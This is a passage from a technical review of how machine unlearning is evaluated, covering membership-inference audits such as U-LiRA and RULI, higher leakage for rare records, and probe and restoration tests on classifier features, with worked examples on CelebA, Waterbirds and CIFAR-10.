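On CelebA, the attack classifies 98.4% of the deleted blond men as members even when the model was retrained without them. The original model is almost as accurate on new faces (95.9%) as on retained ones (96.2%), so the losses differ very little. There are also about eight retained faces for every validation face, and the paper doesn't mention balancing them. Without balancing, an attack could be right 89% of the time by always answering "member". The share of the 693 deleted pictures classified as non-members is 0.9% for the original model and 1.6% for the retrained one, or about six and eleven pictures. At a deletion ratio of 0.1 the order reverses, with 0.5% for the original model and 0.2% for the retrained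 one.

Matching the retrained model's score on CelebA therefore doesn't show whether a method has forgotten the deleted records. *SMI* (2026) calls this illusory forgetting, where the attack's failure looks like successful deletion.

The attack works to some extent on Waterbirds, but its score also depends on how hard the pictures are to classify. The model retrained with group-DRO scores 21.4%, lower than the original model, although it was not trained on the deleted pictures. It classifies waterbirds on land well, so their loss is low and they look like training data. By contrast, SalUn scores 90.5%, far above any retrained model, because training on false labels raised the loss on the deleted pictures. An unusually high loss can also reveal that a record was deleted, although De Min and colleagues write that a higher score means better privacy protection.

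### Attacks calibrated for each record

A single loss threshold works poorly because some records have a high loss whether or not the model trained on them. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker instead trains many shadow models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks whether the audited model's loss on that record is more typical of the first group or the second.

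Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to unlearning. Their version, U-LiRA, works as follows for a record $x$ with label $y$:

1. Train shadow models with the record and then unlearn it, using the method under test.
2. Train other shadow models without the record.
3. For each model, take the probability $p$ of the correct label and convert it to log-odds, $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
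4. Fit a normal curve to the log-odds from the unlearned models, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and another to those from the models that never saw the record, with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$.
5. Compute $\phi$ for the audited model and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}.$$

If $\Lambda$ is above 1, the attack classifies the record as training data that was later unlearned. Suppose the log-odds average 2 after unlearning and 0 for models never trained on the record, both with a standard deviation of 1. An audited model with $\phi=1.8$ then gives $\Lambda\approx5$, or an 83% probability that it was trained on the record.

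Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method 40 times on each network, deleting 200 images of one class each time. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack that uses one rule for all records were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or L1-sparse, the simpler attack was right less than 55% of the time, and U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times as large. The simpler attack's result alone would suggest that the deletion had mostly worked.

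An unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retained set also made nearly 70% of the retained images in the class easier to recognise as training data. Deleting some people's data can therefore reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. These networks were trained without data augmentation and reached only 73% test accuracy, so they probably memorised more than a well-trained classifier would.

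Given this finding, reweighting probably makes the six waterbirds on land that remain after a 90% deletion easier to recognise as training data, because it repeats them. De Min and colleagues run their attack only on the forget set, so they don't test this.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No test has become standard, but U-LiRA remains the usual starting point. *WARP* (2025), for example, uses it as a strong baseline for attackers who see only a model's outputs. The paper stresses that the shadow models must use the same unlearning method and settings as the audited model.

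*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* identifies a flaw in U-LiRA's comparison. An edit changes a model's outputs on records it never saw, as well as on the deleted ones. If an edit lowers accuracy on all waterbirds on land, new pictures from that group may also look unlike those in a retrained model. U-LiRA can then mistake general damage for traces of membership. The paper's own attack, RULI, therefore asks two separate questions:

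- **Privacy:** in the edited model, do deleted records look different from records that were never in the training data?
- **Closeness to retraining:** do the edited model's outputs on deleted records look different from a retrained model's outputs on them?

The answers on privacy and closeness to retraining can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, after unlearning with L1-sparse, RULI was right only 54.4% of the time on the privacy question, so an outsider would have had trouble picking out the deleted records. But the edited model clearly didn't behave like a retrained one, since RULI was right 81.1% of the time on closeness to retraining.

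RULI also concentrates on records that are easy to recognise before unlearning, and mixes them with ordinary records in the forget set. In the results for SCRUB, testing these records raised the detection rate more than using the better attack did. Detection was measured with 1% of unseen records wrongly flagged, so guessing would find 1% of deleted records. U-LiRA found 1.1% of randomly chosen deleted records from one class and 8.6% of the easily recognised ones, while RULI found 11.8% of the easily recognised ones.

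Unlearning can also reduce accuracy on easily recognised records that stay in the training set. On CIFAR-10, a model unlearned with L1-sparse was 94.8% accurate on the retained set, but only 45.1% accurate on the easily recognised records within it. A retrained model scored 99.8% and 96.2%. Small groups tend to contain more of these records, so unlearning could erase much of what the model had learned about a small group's remaining members.

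With 1,200 target records, the RULI attack takes about 36 times as much compute as training a single shadow model, and the U-LiRA attack takes about 270 times as much. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a test that uses less compute. It checks for statistical dependence within a whole subset of records and needs no extra models.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turn membership inference into a test of certified deletion, in which $e^\epsilon$ limits how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining. Their auditor works in four steps:

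1. Divide some of the data into batches and pick half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on those batches and the retained data, then unlearn the batches.
3. Guess from the finished model which batches it had trained on, skipping the uncertain ones.
4. Repeat, and calculate the smallest $\epsilon$ that could plausibly explain so many correct guesses.

For methods with certified guarantees, this lower bound on $\epsilon$ was very small. For common approximate methods, such as gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retained set, it often exceeded 50 or 60. Exact unlearning has an $\epsilon$ of zero, and a value of 50 allows a ratio of about $5\times10^{21}$. The bound covers many batches at once, so it doesn't mean any one person is that exposed. A small bound doesn't prove that a guarantee holds, since a better attack might produce a larger one.

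### Higher leakage for rare records

Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested whether rare records are harder to delete. One of their datasets was a collection of Enron emails, in which phone numbers reveal where people live. Houston's area code appears 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once.

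They fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, and compared three forget sets of equal size, each 1% of the training data:

- **Random:** emails chosen at random.
- **Planted:** the same random emails, with the area code changed to 484 before training.
- **Minority:** real emails with the rarest area codes.

Only the area code differs between the random and planted emails, so any extra leakage must come from it. Wei and colleagues measured leakage with the AUC of an attack, which is the chance that it ranks a random deleted email as more likely to be a member than a random test email:

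$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Zero is ideal. A positive value means that the model still remembers the emails, and a negative value means that it treats them as stranger than a retrained model would. These are the results for GPT-2 with an attack based on the loss:

| Method | Random | Planted | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
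| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Random labels | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Retraining the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuning the last layers | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning (training with added noise) | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

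In every row, leakage is at least 40% higher for the planted and minority emails than for random ones. Across three datasets, both models and three attacks, it was usually at least 20% higher. The exceptions were mainly with Llama-2. After gradient ascent, for example, leakage measured by the loss attack was −0.562 for random emails and −0.464 for minority ones, so the random emails were more exposed.

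The first row shows that the difference existed before any unlearning. The model had memorised the rare emails more strongly, and most methods removed too little to change that. Each method could use only as much computation as ten passes over the forget set, about 2% of the original fine-tuning, which limited how much it could remove. The results therefore show that rare records start out more exposed and usually stay so, but not that unlearning itself works less well on them. With GPT-2, each forget set also had only 100 emails.

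An average over the forget set can hide almost all of this difference. If 5% of a forget set were minority emails and the rest were random, SCRUB's overall leakage would be about 0.175, barely above the 0.167 for random emails alone, while leakage for the minority emails would still be 0.321. Wei and colleagues propose reporting the worst of the three cases. By that standard, Langevin unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and the quality of the language model.

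*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that had not undergone unlearning. Small subgroups were more exposed to membership inference on every dataset it tested. Some fairness methods reduced the risk for particular subgroups, while others shifted it unevenly between them.

### Comparing outputs with retrained models

A model that answers at random passes a membership test, because it treats deleted and new records alike. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, therefore compare edited models directly with retrained ones. For each record they use the margin, which measures how strongly a model prefers the correct label to the others. Training is partly random, so the margin varies from model to model. They compare its distribution over 100 retrained models with its distribution over 100 edited ones:

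$$\text{KLoM}(x)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{margins of retrained models on }x\;\Vert\;\text{margins of edited models on }x\big).$$

KLoM stands for KL divergence of margins, and a score of zero means the distributions are identical. If both are normal with the same standard deviation, the score is 0.5 when their means are one standard deviation apart and 2 when they are two apart.

Methods that raise the loss on deleted records often fail by this measure because each record should end up with the loss it would have in a model retrained without the deleted data, and that value is not available to the method. SCRUB reaches the right loss for different images at different times, so whenever it stops, it has raised the loss too much on some images and too little on others. In these experiments, earlier methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

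Georgiev and colleagues instead predict the retrained model's outputs from the influence of each training record, then fine-tune the original model to match them. This came close to full retraining with a small fraction of the compute. But that fraction excludes the compute for the predictions, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models in one experiment. The method saves compute overall only if many deletion requests use the same predictions.

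They report the 95th percentile of KLoM separately for deleted, retained and validation records, along with the average of those three figures. The 95th percentile can miss failures in small groups. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the original Waterbirds training set, so they could all have terrible scores without changing the 95th percentile. The scores should be reported for each group.

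Georgiev and colleagues allow any useful models that don't depend on the deleted records to serve as the reference. Reweighted retraining nearly meets this condition, so it can be the reference for edits meant to protect the deleted group.

### Matching the comparison records by group

Most attacks on an edited model compare deleted records with new ones. When one group supplies most of the deletions, the two sets differ in their mix of groups, so an attack can succeed by recognising the group. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) warns that different input distributions can make an attack's accuracy misleading, and recommends using comparison records with the same distribution as the deleted records. Hayes and colleagues did this for classes by taking the deleted and comparison images from the same class.

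Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of new waterbirds on land have a high loss, compared with 10% of new pictures from other groups. The forget set has 100 waterbirds on land. An ordinary comparison set of 100 new pictures has ten waterbirds on land, so 15 pictures have a high loss (six from that group and nine from the others). A matched comparison set has 100 new waterbirds on land, 60 of them with a high loss. The attack guesses which set a picture came from using only its loss, with whichever rule works better.

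| Edited model | Deleted pictures with high loss | Attack accuracy, ordinary comparison | Attack accuracy, matched comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten the pictures | 60 of 100 | 72.5% | 50% |
| Still remembers them | 20 of 100 | 52.5% | 70% |

With the ordinary comparison set, the deleted pictures seem recognisable as training data from the model that has unlearned them, and almost unrecognisable from the model that still retains information about them. Matching the comparison set by group reverses both results, which makes them correct.

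The attack that De Min and colleagues use has this weakness on Waterbirds. It is trained on retained pictures, 0.6% of which show waterbirds on land after half of that group is deleted, and on validation pictures, about 11% of which do. A high loss therefore partly indicates the group, which probably makes the deleted pictures look more like non-members in every model. Training the attack only on retained and validation pictures from that group would avoid this, but only 28 of the retained pictures are from the group.

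If the forget set covers several groups, the attack should run separately within each one. With $A_g$ as its accuracy in group $g$ and $D_{f,g}$ as the deleted records from that group, the overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_g\frac{|D_{f,g}|}{|D_f|}\,A_g.$$

The individual values of $A_g$ should be reported as well, since the total can hide a small group.

Another solution is to keep the records fixed and change the model, as in the comparison of original and retrained models above. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this a fixed-data audit. Every model is then tested on the same group mix, but the audit needs a retrained model. The same paper finds that the choice of attack can change which unlearning method looks best, so it is sensible to use more than one attack.

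Subtracting a retrained model's score may not isolate what a model has memorised about individual records. In the Enron experiment, all the planted emails share the area code 484, while the test emails almost never contain it. A model trained on the planted emails learns that 484 is a common code, which should lower its loss on any email containing it, even one it wasn't trained on. A model retrained without the planted emails doesn't learn this, so the subtraction leaves the effect in place. Some of the extra leakage for planted emails may therefore be information about the group, which doesn't identify any particular email, though unlearning should remove it too. Testing on new emails with the code 484 would separate this effect from memorisation of individual emails.

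Matching by group assumes that the deleted records are typical of their group. A "blind" attack can check this by trying to tell deleted records from comparison records without using the model. If it does better than chance, the two sets still differ and need closer matching. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* leaves out the deletion of whole classes because a blind attack would beat any attack on the model.

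For very small groups, even a well-matched attack may be inconclusive. With 28 deleted pictures and 28 new ones, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so an accuracy below roughly 63% could be chance. Measuring how many deleted records an attack finds at a 1% false alarm rate requires at least 100 new records from the group, because with fewer, a single false alarm would exceed that rate.

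## Testing what the model's internal features still contain

Accuracy scores and most membership tests use only a classifier's outputs, so they don't show whether an edit removed information from the features or only changed the final layer. Researchers check this by examining the features directly.

### Imitating forgetting with the final layer

Changing a single number can make a model stop predicting a class. The final layer gives class $k$ the score

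$$z_k(x)=w_k\cdot f_\theta(x)+b_k,$$

where $b_k$ is a constant, the class's bias term. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, subtracted 15 from this constant for one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-18. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the model no longer mistook their images for the forgotten class. The change took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took 33 minutes, and it left every feature untouched.

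Ordinary training on the retained set also lowers this constant. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss on one image with respect to $b_k$ is $p_k-1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability. A class missing from the data is never correct, so every training step lowers its constant. A low constant therefore doesn't prove cheating, although how low it is can be informative. Based on the published scores, the forgotten class's constant differed from the average of the others by 0.03 in the original model, 0.16 after retraining and 15 after the manual change.

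Zheng and colleagues propose a score that is higher when differences are smaller. The retrained model scores 86.3 and the original model scores 97.1, even though the original has forgotten nothing. The two unlearning methods they propose freeze the feature extractor, so they can't remove anything from the features.

Standard unlearning methods can work similarly. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, restricted several of them to updating only the final layer. On CIFAR-10, SalUn reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero whether it updated the whole network or only that layer, and accuracy on the retained data was about 93% in both cases.

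A group within a label is harder to hide this way, because lowering the constant for "waterbird" would also affect waterbirds on water. But the final layer could give more weight to the background, and the model would then classify waterbirds on land as "landbirds" without any change to its features.

### Probes and nearest-centre classifiers

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features of an existing model. If it predicts a property accurately, the features contain that property in a form that is easy to read. A nearest-centre classifier is simpler. It averages the features of each class to get a centre $\mu_k$, then assigns each image to the closest one:

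$$\hat y(x)=\arg\min_k\lVert f_\theta(x)-\mu_k\rVert.$$

Gao and colleagues applied both to models that had forgotten one CIFAR-10 class. The table shows test accuracy on that class in percent.

| Model | Own final layer | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Random false labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
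| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |

In a well-trained network, the images of each class cluster together, and the final layer's weights for that class point towards the cluster. Gao and colleagues found that after unlearning, the forgotten class's cluster mostly remained, but the weights for that class had turned away from it.

A high probe score alone doesn't show that deletion failed. The retrained model never saw the forgotten class, yet a probe can recognise 77% of that class's images. On CIFAR-100, the probe's accuracy on a forgotten class was higher after retraining (85.2%) than in the original model (75.0%). Features learned from other classes also describe the missing one, and the probe is trained on labelled examples of that class.

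Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, therefore subtract the retrained model's score:

$$\text{forgetting gap}=\text{probe accuracy}(\text{edited})-\text{probe accuracy}(\text{retrained}).$$

For the linear-probe column above, this gives 15 points for SalUn and −3 for SCRUB, although SCRUB's nearest-centre accuracy is still eight points above the retrained model's. Gao and colleagues instead treat lower probe accuracy as better. They count it as an advantage that their method scores below the retrained model, although a deletion request doesn't require this.

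On chest X-rays, Yu and colleagues found a gap of about 15 points for a method that had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Another method had a gap of −9 points, but a negative gap can also be a sign of damage. That method's accuracy on the retained classes was only 34%, compared with 93% after retraining.

They also deleted random records and trained linear probes to tell the deleted records from the retained ones. The probes were right about half the time for every model, including the retrained one. The results don't include the original model, but the probes also scored about 50% on the fine-tuned model, whose features had barely changed. Linear probes therefore seem unable to verify that individual records have been deleted.

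### Readable information and used information

A probe shows what someone could extract from the features, but the model's own final layer may not use that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to test this by removing the information and measuring how the model's predictions change. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model relied on the information. Activation patching instead copies part of one input's internal features into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes patching as a test of whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, whereas removal tests what happens without it.

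Both approaches can fail if the probe relies on a property other than the one it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for one property can rely partly on another correlated property, even when the first property's own features would be enough. A background probe on Waterbirds may therefore rely partly on features of the bird, and removing the features it uses would then damage bird recognition too. Probing only images that share a label largely avoids this problem.

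Models trained on Waterbirds can have features that identify the bird but still misclassify it because the background overrides that information. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 whose worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They trained another model without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary pictures and 94% on grey backgrounds.

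Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied DFR to models from standard training and from group-DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1% with standard training and went from 90.6% to 90% with group-DRO. Group-DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from how the final layer weighted the features, not from better features.

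But DFR leaves the features unchanged, and Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) conclude in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the repaired models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Restoring a forgotten class

Restoration tests change the features slightly and check whether the forgotten behaviour returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's output as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. They selected the features most specific to the forgotten class and moved their values towards, and far beyond, those in the original model:

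$$\hat h_j=h_j^{\text{edited}}+10\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}}-h_j^{\text{edited}}\big).$$

The rest of the edited network then processed the result. In a model unlearned with random false labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 birds rose from 0% to 100%. Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods they tested suppress a class rather than remove it.

But accuracy also rose from 0% to at least 95.7% in a model retrained without the birds. The paper attributes this to the network's pretraining on a large image collection. That may be part of the reason, but the test may also supply the missing information itself, because it takes its values from the original model and exaggerates the difference tenfold. EU-K, the only method with no restoration at any layer, resets and retrains the last layers. If the tested layers come before those, they are identical to the original model's and the formula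 changes nothing, so a score of zero would be compatible with fully intact features.

Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only for the forgotten class, so their results don't show whether the model also began to classify other images as birds. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows why this matters. They trained small networks to reconstruct 16 known features from four numbers, then to suppress one feature. Resetting one constant in the final layer partly restored detection of that feature, raising AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. A different change also increased the suppressed output, but the output was higher when the feature was absent than when it was present, and AUROC fell to 0.159.

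### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji designed the Association Restoration Test (ART) for links between a label and an attribute. It takes nothing from another model. It amplifies what is already in each picture's features and applies the model's own final layer. For Waterbirds, it works as follows, with $h=f_\theta(x)$ as the features and $\mu_c$ as their average for label $c$:

1. **Find the background direction within each label.** Centre the features and remove half of the part that lies along the line between the two labels' averages:
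$$\tilde h=(I-\rho P)(h-\mu_c),\qquad \rho=0.5,$$
where $P$ projects onto that line. Then subtract the average $\tilde h$ for one background from the average for the other, and scale the result to length one. This is the direction $u_c$.

2. **Discard weak directions.** Measure each picture's position along the direction, $u_c\cdot\tilde h$. With $m_1,m_2$ as the average positions for the two backgrounds and $s_1,s_2$ as the standard deviations, compute
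$$T_c=\frac{|m_2-m_1|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}.$$
Keep the direction only if $T_c$ exceeds 0.5 and there are at least 20 examples with each background.

3. **Amplify what remains.** Move each test picture further along the direction of its true label:
$$h'=h+\beta\,\big[u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\big]\,u_c.$$
The default $\beta=2$ triples the picture's distance from the label's average along $u_c$.

4. **Apply the original final layer** to $h'$ and compare the predictions with those for $h$.

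Because the final layer is linear, its response is easy to calculate. If $w$ is the difference between the weights for "waterbird" and "landbird", amplification changes the difference between their scores by

$$\beta\,\big[u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\big]\,(w\cdot u_c).$$

Suppose "waterbird" leads by 2 points for a picture of a waterbird on land. The picture lies 1.5 units from the average towards land, and each unit in that direction lowers the lead by 1 point ($w\cdot u_c=-1$). Adding twice the 1.5-unit offset changes the lead by $2\times1.5\times(-1)=-3$, to −1, so the model now predicts "landbird". If $w\cdot u_c$ were zero, a probe could still detect the background perfectly, but amplifying it would not change the prediction.

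### Results on three datasets

Lu and Ji trained ResNet-50s with five random seeds on Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour and SpuCoDogs, in which small dogs appear mostly indoors and big dogs outdoors. They compared standard training, group-balanced retraining, group-DRO, DFR and JTT, which gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. They also adapted four unlearning methods to make the attribute harder to predict from the features among examples with the same label.

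The adapted methods largely failed to remove information about the attribute from the model's features. On Waterbirds, linear probes predicted the attribute within each label with 85.0% accuracy after standard training and 84.6% on average across the seven repaired models. The corresponding figures were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs.

Amplification showed larger differences. Each cell below gives, in order, worst-group accuracy before the test, the points lost, and the rise in shortcut errors. Shortcut errors are mistakes that match the shortcut, measured as a percentage of the pictures that contradict it.

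| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.8 / 7.3 / 35.9 | 36.7 / 22.8 / 17.2 | 33.4 / 31.4 / 32.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 / 3.0 / −7.0 | 80.6 / 2.7 / 9.8 | 77.4 / 2.2 / −10.0 |
| Group-DRO | 64.0 / 8.7 / 17.6 | 82.6 / 23.7 / 12.3 | 85.6 / 10.8 / −4.3 |
| DFR | 81.3 / 9.2 / 38.2 | 81.7 / 24.5 / 15.6 | 86.0 / 11.4 / 15.6 |
| JTT | 30.3 / 7.1 / 18.0 | 78.5 / 26.8 / 18.4 | 83.0 / 11.4 / 11.3 |
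| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9 / 28.2 / 37.0 | 81.8 / 35.7 / 19.0 | 70.6 / 36.2 / 34.4 |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3 / 19.9 / 38.4 | 57.2 / 32.8 / 19.8 | 55.8 / 45.8 / 44.4 |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6 / 12.8 / 39.4 | 82.8 / 28.9 / 17.7 | 68.0 / 44.4 / 40.3 |
| Adapted SSD | 36.8 / 20.1 / 42.6 | 81.1 / 47.8 / 21.4 | 64.6 / 21.0 / 20.5 |

Balanced retraining is stable on all three datasets. Adapted SSD looks just as good on CelebA before the test, but then loses 47.8 points, compared with 2.7 for balanced retraining. This suggests that models with similar worst-group accuracy can rely on the shortcut to very different degrees.

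### How much the test proves

The size of a drop depends on how much accuracy a model had to lose. The standard Waterbirds model starts at 11.8%, so its 7.3-point drop is a poor measure of the effect, but the 35.9-point rise in its shortcut errors shows that the effect is strong. On CelebA, group-DRO loses 23.7 points, about as many as standard training's 22.8, but it still has 58.9% worst-group accuracy afterwards, compared with 13.9% for the standard model. By Lu and Ji's rough threshold of 15 points, though, group-DRO, DFR and JTT all have restorable shortcuts on CelebA.

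Some of the published figures can't be right. With two labels, every mistake on a picture that contradicts the shortcut is a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate can be at most 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. After amplification, DFR on Waterbirds has a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, which limits the rate to 27.9%, but the published figures give 55.4%. JTT on SpuCoDogs exceeds the limit even before amplification, and two other cells exceed it by about three points. DFR's apparent stability on Waterbirds is therefore doubtful.

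The Waterbirds models are also unusually weak, even after repair. Group-DRO reaches only 64.0% here, while Kirichenko and colleagues list 91.4% for it. Better-trained models might respond differently.

To check that the drops weren't a general effect of disturbing the features, Lu and Ji moved pictures along random directions, which changed average worst-group accuracy by at most 0.1 points. This is a weak test, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost at right angles to both the picture's features and the final layer's weights. A stronger test, moving pictures along the label direction, lowered worst-group accuracy about as much as ART on Waterbirds (18.0 points against 16.5) and SpuCoDogs (28.0 against 28.3), but hardly increased shortcut errors. The rise in shortcut errors is therefore better evidence of a restored shortcut than the drop in accuracy.

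The choice of $\rho$ matters a lot. On CelebA, the average drop was 38.7 points with no correction for the label direction, 32.2 with the default half correction and 1.9 with the full correction. Most of the effect may have come from disturbing the label itself. But the labels' averages also differ in their mix of women and men, so a full correction removes part of the shortcut too. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

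The drop also depends on the chosen amplification strength, $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ from 2 to 0.25 cut the average CelebA drop from 32.2 points to 4.2, and nothing establishes which strength corresponds to images a model might be given in practice. Using true labels to select the direction also makes the test stronger. With predicted labels, the average drop fell to 25.5 points on CelebA and from 28.3 to 18.5 on SpuCoDogs.

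A model can pass ART even if its features still contain the shortcut. Lu and Ji froze the features of the adapted NegGrad+ model and retrained its final layer on both ordinary and amplified features. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy after amplification rose from 34.4% to 74.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures also improved. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy after amplification rose from 46.1% to 71.1%, but on ordinary pictures it fell 31 points, from 81.8% to 50.6%.

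### Deleted associations and deleted records

If unlearning was meant to break the link between background and bird, it has failed if the final layer can still use what remains of that link. Background information that the final layer does not use is less serious, since the goal was not to make the background unreadable. Group-balanced retraining is a suitable reference for this test.

Testing whether records were deleted calls for a different reference, because finding sex or background in an edited model's features doesn't mean that the deleted records are still there. A model retrained without 28 of the waterbirds on land still learns to recognise backgrounds, and it probably relies on them more than the original model did. ART could therefore show a larger effect in the retrained model than in the original, even though the retrained model never used the deleted pictures. MIU is even designed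 to keep the amount of group information in the features at its original level.

For such a request, the edited model should be compared with one retrained from the same starting weights, using the same probe or the same amplification. The starting weights matter because a network pretrained on ImageNet already has features for birds and landscapes, and the request doesn't cover the ImageNet pictures. These tests measure properties that many pictures share, so even if the two models match perfectly, individual records still need to be tested with membership inference.

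Small groups are also a problem for ART. It estimates its directions on one set of labelled pictures and checks them on another, and Lu and Ji take both sets from held-out training data. If only 28 waterbirds on land remain and are split evenly, each set has 14, fewer than the required 20. The test then leaves all waterbirds unchanged and shows no drop for them, whatever the model has learned. An audit after a large deletion therefore needs labelled pictures from outside the training set, and its report should state which directions the test discarded.
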